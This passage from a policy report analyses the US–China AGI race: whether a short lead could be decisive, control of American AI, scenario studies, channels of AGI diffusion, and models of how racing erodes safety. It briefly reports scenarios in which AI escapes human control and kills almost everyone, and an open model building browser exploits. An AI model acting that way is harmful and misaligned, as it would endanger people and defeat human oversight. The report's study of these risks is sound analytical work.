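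A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Davidson argued that AGI could make an economy's growth rate rise as the economy expands, so that a small head start becomes a large one. If two economies follow the same path seven months apart and each doubles every year, the leader is always 1.5 times as large as the follower. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then six, then three), the leader has grown eightfold after 21 months and is 3.2 times as large as the follower. Six weeks later it is 5.3 times as large.

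Real economies could not follow that path for long without building physical things, which takes time. An AGI could design a better chip factory in an afternoon, but builders would still have to pour the concrete, and toolmakers would have to supply the machines. If AGI cuts the time to build a factory from three years to one, a follower seven months behind will have its own AGI, and could have started its own factory, before the leader's opens. A short lead could become a lasting physical advantage only if AGI shortened construction to a few months.

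Energy is a similar limit, and China may have an advantage there even if it reaches AGI second. It expects to have much more spare electricity for data centres than the United States, and its manufacturing industry is larger. If AGI's designs leaked or China soon matched them, China might be able to build them in greater numbers. But the United States would still have several times as many AI chips when China reached AGI. It could therefore keep an advantage after its lead ended, by running more copies of an equally good system.

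Organisations would also take time to adopt AGI. Generals would want to test its plans before using them in a war, and ministries and companies would have to change how they work. A government in a hurry could skip some of this, but it would then rely on a system it had used for only a few months.

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because they need no factories, so they may be the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into power. But the leading country could not count on being the only one able to launch them. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A country with better AI would probably find more weaknesses and repair its own systems faster, but a rival a few months behind could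 still do serious damage.

Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to dominance. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop every missile fired in return. Nobody could realistically test such an attack beforehand. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect important systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Therefore, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power.

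Fearon's argument is stronger against conquest than against other kinds of dominance. A country that could not invade China might still take most of China's export markets, set the terms on which other governments got AGI, or pull so far ahead in technology that only nuclear weapons protected China. The argument also depends on AGI not quickly leading to AI far beyond human ability, whose military uses nobody can predict with confidence. Seven months would be a very short time to achieve any of this at the present pace of progress, but perhaps not if 70 months' worth of progress happened in that time.

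### Who would hold the lead inside the United States

The United States' AI has many owners, although this report has so far treated the country as a single actor. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, rent much of their compute.

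Control of an American AGI could be split among the laboratory that built it, a cloud company and the government. The laboratory would have the weights and the people who understood them, the cloud company might own the chips, and the government would have legal authority. Each could stop the others from using the AGI, but none could easily run it alone. A laboratory cut off by its cloud provider could not run the weights at scale, and a government that seized the data centre would still need engineers willing to work for it.

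The US government's power to shut down a model is much better established than its power to take one over or direct its work. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that officials could get a model switched off within hours. Taking control of an AGI would be much harder. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president demand priority for government contracts, but nobody has tested it on a company's model weights, and the courts might take longer to decide the matter than the lead would last.

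Officials would also need to know that an AGI existed. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic but still could not freely use its internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. A company worried about its competitors therefore has a commercial reason to withhold information that would also matter to the state.

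Competition between American companies gives the government some protection, because with two or three suppliers close together it can refuse one company's terms and turn to another. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the ECI in October 2026, and Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February. When Fable 5.2 took the lead in November, it was five points ahead of Astra, which is roughly four months of progress at the rate OpenAI's models had been improving (about 14 points a year).

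That protection could disappear under the same conditions that would make the national lead decisive. If research became ten times faster, a four-month lead would be worth 40 months at the old pace, and the leading company might leave its American rivals as far behind as its Chinese ones. The White House would then depend on one firm. It might try to prevent this by forcing companies to merge their projects, which would speed up the leader but also give very few people control of the whole American lead.

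A Chinese lead would probably come under state control more easily, and so sooner, than an American one. China's government has already undone the sale of Manus, a company that had left the country, and its draft export rules would give it a say over the most advanced models. This difference in control is one reason that comparing the two countries' models can be misleading about power, since a government that fully controls the second-best AI might be able to act faster than one still negotiating over the best.

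### What the scenario studies assume

Several groups have described how such a race might end. Their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different things about how fast AI research will become and how few organisations will control it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over research until it makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models and stays only months behind. In one ending, the Americans keep going because they fear losing this small lead, and AI that nobody controls kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down, combine the companies' compute and build AI that obeys them, but this gives enormous power to a small committee of officials and executives rather than to the American state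 in the ordinary sense.

These results require an acceleration far beyond the doubling at Anthropic, followed soon by factories that can produce robots in huge numbers. The early part of the scenario has held up better than sceptics expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's findings as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But being on schedule for a twofold speed-up is weak evidence for a fiftyfold one, since the obstacles that Davidson worries about would appear between the two.

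*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to saying that a lead would be decisive. It assumes that countries fail to agree on limits and that AI can provide an overwhelming advantage. The race then ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates permanently, a rival attacks before the leader becomes too strong to stop, or people lose control of AI. This conclusion is hard to reject if AI can provide such an advantage, but assuming that it can largely presupposes that a lead would be decisive. Fearon's case is largely against that assumption.

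RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) is more open-ended, setting out eight possible futures, some of which favour the United States and some its rivals. It treats the centralisation of AGI development as one of the main differences between them. A government can gain a great deal if AGI is built by a few organisations working with it, but states in general lose power to companies and other groups if many organisations can build it. The size of the American lead over China matters less then, because neither government has a monopoly to exploit.

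*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, also sorts its five scenarios by how centralised AI is and by whether automated research speeds up progress or progress stays gradual. In "Big AI", a shortage of hardware holds China back while a few American companies take over the market. In one ending, these companies become so powerful that even governments cannot challenge them. This might be what an American lead looks like without state control. In "Plateau", progress stalls, and American and Chinese military analysts decide that AI will not give anyone a decisive edge.

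"Plateau" predicted that progress would level off by late 2026, but Fable 5.2 was then setting a record above the earlier trend. This makes the faster scenarios more credible, though some more than others. Of their assumptions, a further acceleration of research is the easiest to believe on present evidence. It is harder to believe that a government could take control of an AGI and use it to build something decisive in the months before its rival caught up.

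## How quickly AGI would spread from one network to another

If laboratories keep selling access to their best models and publishing weights as they do now, a rival network would probably have a model as good as the first AGI within about a year. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to ten months. That record would be a poor guide if the leading states closed their models or kept an AGI secret. A country with the weights would also need enough chips to run them widely.

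AI can spread through capability diffusion, in which other developers obtain an equally capable model, or through use diffusion, in which people and firms put AI to work. The first matters more for who controls AGI, and the second for who grows rich from it. A ministry that pays for access to an American model can use AI but doesn't have the model itself, so it loses that use if the supplier closes its account. A laboratory with a first-rate model and few chips has the capability but can't run it for many users.

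### Paid access

When a foreign customer pays to use a model over the internet, only questions and answers cross the border. The customer needs money, a connection and an account. AI spreads fastest this way, since a new model can reach most of the world on the day of its release. This kind of access is also the easiest to stop, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

Paid access could shrink even without a government order. Serving foreign customers uses scarce chips in the supplier's data centres, and a company with an AGI might gain more by using those chips for its own research than by selling access.

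### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in other countries can download the whole model. A three-terabyte file takes less than seven hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, so people outside China could download the model 11 days after it was announced.

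A government that wants to stop this has to act before the model is published, as China's draft licensing rules would allow. After that, users can adapt the model, rename it and build it into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warns that tracing these versions is far harder than finding Huawei equipment on a phone mast.

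Licences are a weaker barrier. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba and DeepSeek were making theirs more permissive in 2025. By November 2026, however, the House Homeland Security Committee had reported that some new Chinese licences required large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American company with a legal department will probably comply with such terms, but a foreign state that wants AGI has little reason to.

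### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI, its combined benchmark index. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a longer lag, using about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

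The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. Private benchmarks are therefore the better guide to AGI, which would have to do work that nobody had prepared it for. But the longer figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have helped its models pass thresholds early.

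Both figures are backward-looking, like the lags between American and Chinese models, so an open model can take longer than the measured lag to match today's best closed one. At Moonshot's pace of about 13.8 ECI points a year, an open model would need seven months to make up 8 points, although the measured lag was only four months.

Some abilities spread faster than others. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. The trend in general ability implied that a Chinese model would take about 11 months to match Mythos Preview. The committee was arguing for action against Chinese models and did not name the developer, but the two figures are compatible because one concerns a single skill and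 the other general ability. Some of AGI's most useful skills would probably reach a second network well before the rest.

### What it takes to run free weights

Kimi K3 costs nothing to download but a great deal to run. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding a single copy takes

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips

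before the model has served any users. Each conversation then needs memory of its own, and K3 can handle conversations of up to a million tokens.

Engineers can reduce the number of chips a model needs by storing each parameter less precisely. Moonshot published K3 in a format that stores most parameters in four bits, or half a byte, each, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The weights then need at least 1.4 terabytes of memory, which takes at least 18 H100s. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer ones with more memory, but those are the chips whose sale to China the United States restricts most tightly.

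K3's design saves computation more than memory. The model contains 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them, plus two shared ones, for each token. That greatly reduces the computation needed for each answer. But the next token may need a different 16, so the operator has to keep all 896 in memory.

A university or a hospital group could afford 35 chips, but running an AGI across an economy would take many more. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s and the other G7 countries together had about 79,000, according to the estimate in the memo on a multinational AI project. If each of those had an H100's memory, the United States could hold about 31,000 copies of a model that needed 35 chips, and the other G7 countries about 2,300. One copy can serve many people at once, so even 2,300 copies could do a lot of work. But the United States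 could get about 14 times as much labour from the same free file as the other G7 countries could.

A country without enough chips could rent them abroad, but it would lose much of the independence that open weights offer. Although the supplier could not take back the model, it could stop the country from running it by switching off the machines.

### Distillation

Distillation also relies on a model's answers crossing the border, but the customer uses them to train its own model. The customer still needs a reasonably strong model to start from, chips to train it on and engineers who can select good examples. The owner of a closed model can try to detect and block customers who distill it, but a customer can run an open-weight model privately without anyone noticing.

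Chinese developers routinely distil American models, according to a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company records and government documents in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Their paper appeared in November 2024, less than three months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly.

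The American government objects to the scale of distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge. In their joint advisory (2026), the agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and acknowledge that it is also a legitimate research technique.

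China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) that distillation is common practice, that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson mostly defended distillation in general rather than addressing what the six companies did.

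After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, the company said it had not distilled K3 from any other model. The timing supports this denial for Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to the public for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot announced K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could still have used older American models.

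Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The amount of text used in training supports the second view, at least for a model's general knowledge. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Even 36 billion distilled tokens would be only 0.1% of that. But the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, use much less text, so a small number of excellent examples could matter a good deal.

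Distillation can bring a follower closer to the leader but is a poor way to overtake. Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

American companies are trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October 2026, when the US government had still not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over the practice. The following month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the government and the laboratories clamping down at the same time. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, that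 could suggest distillation mattered as much as US officials think. But the new chip rule took effect in the same months, so it will be hard to tell whether the limits on distillation or the chip rule caused the slowdown.

### Theft

Theft, like publication, would give a rival the model's weights. The rival would still need chips and capable engineers, and would not automatically get the methods behind the model or any later improvements. Export rules would not prevent theft, so the main barrier is the laboratory's own security.

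No reliable figure exists for how long it takes to steal a model's weights, because a victim may not know about the theft and a successful thief has no reason to announce it. The American accusations of distillation don't provide one, since they concern the use of a model's answers rather than the theft of its weights. One case gives a rough idea of how fast leaked weights can spread. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and the weights were circulating online about a week later. But Meta had sent copies to many people, and a laboratory would presumably guard an AGI much more closely.

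China could probably use a stolen AGI much sooner than the Soviet Union could use the stolen design for the atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained the American plutonium design in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, largely because it first had to produce the plutonium. China already has large data centres, so if it stole an AGI's weights, it could probably run some copies within weeks, though its shortage of chips would limit how many.

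### Independent rediscovery

A rival can also work out for itself how to build an AGI, knowing only that somebody has done it, although published papers, departing employees and the behaviour of the finished product usually provide hints. It needs its own researchers, data, and compute for both the experiments and the final training. Chip controls are therefore a more serious barrier to rediscovery than to any of the other channels.

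In the best-known recent case, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same benchmark thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek published its method, and many people took R1 as proof that a Chinese laboratory could reach the frontier on its own. But the three American agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1. If they are right, DeepSeek took 4.3 months using both rediscovery and distillation, and rediscovery alone would have taken longer.

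The time also depends on how AGI was achieved. If it comes from a clever training method, a rival may find the same method soon after learning that one exists. But learning that AGI required training on ten times as many chips as before will not help a rival that cannot get them.

### Why wide use might matter more than being first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain lasting economic power from new technologies much more by using them widely than by inventing them first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that one nation can rarely keep all the innovations in such a technology to itself. The advantage goes to the country that spreads it through its whole economy,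 which depends more on educating and training large numbers of competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

He cites Japan as a warning. In the late twentieth century it led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with their American counterparts in productivity, but those that used it heavily fell far behind, and Japan's overall productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had a similar weakness, since it could produce inventions but lacked the markets to spread them.

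Ding thinks China will adopt AI less effectively the more the Communist Party directs the effort, because small and medium-sized businesses have to find their own uses for AI. He criticises American chip controls because they are based on the idea that a country leads by monopolising innovation, and he prefers policies that spread AI through the American economy.

Two of Ding's assumptions may not hold for AGI. A shortage of engineers slowed the spread of electricity and computers, but an AGI could do much of the engineers' work itself. Firms would still have to reorganise and buy equipment, but this might take years instead of decades. Ding also assumes that rivals soon obtain the technology. If one state could keep AGI to itself for long enough to gain a decisive military advantage, wide use elsewhere would come too late to matter. His argument is therefore strongest if AI capability spreads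 quickly, as it has so far.

### Who uses Chinese open models

Chinese models now dominate the open part of AI. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Cumulative downloads, in millions, grew as follows:

| Origin of the model | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 | 1,150 | 11.9 times |
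| United States | 177 | 723 | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 | 163 | 2.5 times |

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the downloads of Chinese models. In February 2026, 70% of the new models that developers adapted from an existing one were based on a Chinese model, up from 10% in November 2023.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems may download the same small model thousands of times, while a large company may download a model once and run it for millions of customers. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source can track all use, because anyone can run an open model on private machines. The amount of text that models process is better evidence. On OpenRouter, a service that lets users switch between models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months, though those figures cover only the ten most popular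 open models each month.

The totals also depend heavily on small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which can run on a single chip, made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. Kimi K3 is at least 280 times as large as these models. The Chinese lead is much less clear among big models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times the target for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

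Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used in their work, not just mentioned. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight family, and Qwen alone appeared in 22%. After statistical adjustment, Chinese open models appeared in 37.1% of papers with an author at a Chinese institution, but only 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

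This fits poorly with the finding by Jin and colleagues that American and Chinese scientists use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Dunivin's data is newer, running to June 2026, and covers only papers where researchers had to choose one model family, which makes it a better test of preference than data from papers comparing many models. If the fourfold difference is right, use can follow national lines even when anyone can download the models. Language, habit and the models that local colleagues know all affect the choice.

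American businesses use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. When the Trump administration considered restrictions in the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing the restrictions, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined. But the House Homeland Security Committee concedes that much of this use is hard to track.

### The two loops

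Writing for the US–China commission, Luong argues that openness and manufacturing reinforce each other in China through two loops. In the digital loop, a laboratory publishes a model, outsiders adapt and improve it, and other laboratories build on the improvements, which attracts more users. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use AI and produce data that nobody could collect from the internet. Developers use this data to improve their models, which are then put to more uses.

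Small models connect the digital loop, where companies train frontier models, to the physical one. A factory in Guangdong, for example, uses high-definition cameras and AI to inspect its products, which has cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves about $140,000 a year. Such a factory can take a small open model, train it further on pictures from its own production line and run it on modest hardware, so it does not need a frontier model. Luong concludes that American chip controls target the digital loop and largely miss the physical one.

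The argument is persuasive about manufacturing but less so about AGI. Training a model on images of a million circuit boards makes it better at inspecting them, but it is unclear how much that would help a laboratory build a system that can do most intellectual work. Factory data might be more valuable after AGI, when countries with AGI would need robots to act in the physical world. China also does not keep all the benefit of the digital loop, because anyone, including American laboratories, can study and build on the published models.

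Luong also describes limits on China's data. A co-founder of Z.ai wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered", and strict rules on personal data restrict what China's largest apps can share with other developers. It is also unclear whether China is ahead in using AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries give contradictory results, depending on who was surveyed and how adoption was defined.

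### Three ways AGI might spread

How long the rest of the world would wait depends mostly on what the first two countries to reach AGI do with their models.

| Channel | Weights stay open | Both powers close their best models | AGI is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Available in most countries | Approved customers only | None |
| Open weights | AGI follows within months | Weaker models only | Weaker models only |
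| Distillation | Easy once an AGI is open | Difficult | Impossible without access |
| Theft | Saves a few months | Fastest route for a rival | Fastest route, if a rival knows what to steal |
| Rediscovery | Helped by published models | Slower | Slowest, because nobody knows it is possible |

If leading Chinese laboratories keep publishing their best models, present lags in capability remain a fair guide to future ones. The lag of eight to ten months measured on private benchmarks is the safer estimate, but even that could be too short if American laboratories stop selling the models that Chinese laboratories learn from. Past adoption is a much worse guide to how AGI would spread. People have downloaded Qwen a billion times largely because its small versions run on ordinary equipment, whereas an AGI that needed 35 or more chips per copy would spread quickly only to countries with data centres.

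This scenario depends on companies continuing to release open models, and they could stop. Alibaba has released more open models than any other popular developer, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid service. Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that Beijing's support for open models will last.

If both powers closed their best models, the gap between open and closed models would no longer help predict when others would get AGI, because no open AGI would follow. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 would also be a poor guide, since DeepSeek could study OpenAI's product throughout that period. For China, the 16 to 20 months implied by the difference in compute might be a better estimate, though a theft could reduce the delay to weeks. For other countries, there would be no past lag on which to base an estimate. Russian developers, most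 of whom start from Qwen, would have to wait for Beijing's permission.

The United States and China would have to cooperate, at least tacitly, to keep AGI from spreading. If the United States closed its models and China did not, the world would get AGI soon after China did. The country in second place may have the stronger reason to publish its model, since a free AGI would destroy much of the leader's advantage in selling its own.

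If the first AGI were secret, the past lags would not apply, because they are all measured from a public release. Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and a government could hide an AGI for much longer. Rivals comparing themselves with the best public model would think they were closer to the lead than they were. They would also not know that AGI can be built, which is the most useful hint for anyone trying to reproduce it.

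A government could use a hidden AGI for weapons research or to design a better AGI, but it could not put one in every factory, hospital and tax office without its rivals finding out. If Ding is right about where economic power comes from, the government would give up most of the economic benefit for as long as it kept the secret.

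## What division does to safety and the risk of conflict

Dividing AI between rival states probably makes a disaster with AGI more likely. A government that fears coming second has a reason to let its laboratories skip precautions, and one that is already losing has a reason to sabotage the leader. Having several networks would protect people against some dangers, such as rule by whoever owned the only AGI, but not against an AI that could do worldwide damage from one country. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but they announced no limit on how fast either may develop AI.

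### How racing reduces caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

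Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, so winning is worth at most s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore hold back if

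s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to D/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

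A state with a bigger lead has more room to be careful, which is a reasonable argument for chip controls that hold back a rival. But the controls may also make the rival more hostile. If they doubled both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4 and the risk at 60%.

### Hostility and secrecy

Division is likely to increase enmity, but it also hides each side's progress from the other, which can reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2. Capability matters a good deal in this case because a team can gain at most 1 by dropping all its precautions.

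| Enmity | Chance of disaster if both teams know both capabilities | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 30% |
| 1 | 42% | 33% |

Secrecy improves safety here because a team that cannot see a rival close behind does not drop its precautions to stay ahead. Only teams that know their own capability is low take large risks, and they seldom win the race.

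The effect of division on the risk depends on how hostile the two sides would have been without it. If division raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 and hid the teams' capabilities, the risk would rise from 23% to 33%. If enmity had already been 0.9, division would lower the risk from 38% to 33%. Chinese and American companies would compete in an undivided world too, but commercial rivals rarely regard each other's success as a catastrophe, so division probably raises enmity enough to outweigh the safety benefit of secrecy.

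That benefit is also unreliable. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, so that cutting corners matters more, hiding them at enmity 0.5 raises the risk from 42% to 56%. Secrecy can also prevent agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the model of AI takeoff described earlier, cites Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two firms that share the risk of a disaster, and notes that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. A firm cannot tell whether its rival is keeping to an agreement if it cannot see the rival's progress.

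Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With enmity of 1 and public capabilities between 0 and 2, a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53%. Russia would have this effect only if it were close enough to the frontier to have a chance of winning, and it currently isn't.

### What slowing down would achieve

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a single choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead treats it as knowledge that laboratories build up month by month and that makes every later model less dangerous. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at each later stage by about 64%.

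In the model's standard case, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from automated coding to superhuman science, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. If a common rule set the pace, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, not an estimate, so the comparison matters more than either number. Laboratories race because each gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

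By the same equations, a leader that spent seven months only on safety research before starting, without adding any chips, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. That delay would use up the entire average American lead over China, and the risk would still be far higher than under a common rule.

Devoting more compute to safety only partly substitutes for more time. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6% if every laboratory raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25% but remains free to race. This is a problem for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. All six are American, so even if the accord did limit speed, it would not bind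 their Chinese rivals.

In this model, if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In reality, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and American laboratories that keep their own models private can use what Chinese ones publish to go faster.

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues have studied how developers respond to better safety methods. When a system becomes easier to make safe, its developer may use some of the resources saved to make it more powerful. New safety knowledge then reduces the danger by less than its inventors hoped, and under some conditions can increase it. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out because it assumes that the resources needed for safety never change.

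### Whether states are trapped in the race

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that advocates overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook that it makes the other side more likely to race.

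Armstrong and colleagues' way of valuing outcomes shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose two equal states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each has an even chance of being first to a safe AGI, which is worth 1 − e/2 to each of them. If only one races, it is certain to win but has a probability r of causing a disaster, so racing is worth 1 − r. A state that trusts its rival to hold back should therefore do the same if

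e ≤ 2r.

Mutual restraint holds only if enmity is no more than twice the risk of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of when self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, restraint would hold only between states with enmity of 0.3 or less. If each state saw the other's victory as equal to a disaster, an enmity of 1, both would have to believe that racing was at least 50% likely to end in catastrophe. Evidence that AGI is dangerous can therefore make cooperation possible between states that still dislike each other.

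Restraint also requires trust. If a state is sure that its rival will race, holding back gives up any chance of winning without protecting it from the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) follows this logic and finds that the shared danger cancels out of each state's decision, so it restrains neither. That result is persuasive only if the rival would go ahead just as fast and as carelessly. A state that could check on its rival might find that the rival would be slower or more careful.

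Uncertainty about how hard superintelligence is to build may also encourage caution. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leading side may be confident enough to race if it knows how much capability it needs, but under uncertainty neither side can be sure of winning. Governments in the model can only pause completely or race. A real government could also slow down for a few months, which would require less trust from its rival.

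Fear of a rival has already affected policy. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, though it did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The episode shows how politicians use the rivalry to argue against regulation, but it is weak evidence that laboratories test their models less because of China, since companies also have commercial reasons to oppose regulation.

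### Why a trailing state might attack

A state that expects to become permanently weaker has a reason to act before that happens. The leading state could promise not to abuse its AGI, but the weaker state could not enforce that promise later. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state facing superintelligence would not know exactly what was coming but would know that waiting might be fatal, so it might consider preventive action, including war.

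While the networks are only partly separate, each side would lose something by attacking the other's, because each still relies on the other's technology or minerals and both rely on Taiwan's factories. That loss shrinks as the networks become more independent. If China could make all its own advanced chips, for instance, a war that closed TSMC would hurt the United States much more than China, and Beijing would have one less reason to avoid it.

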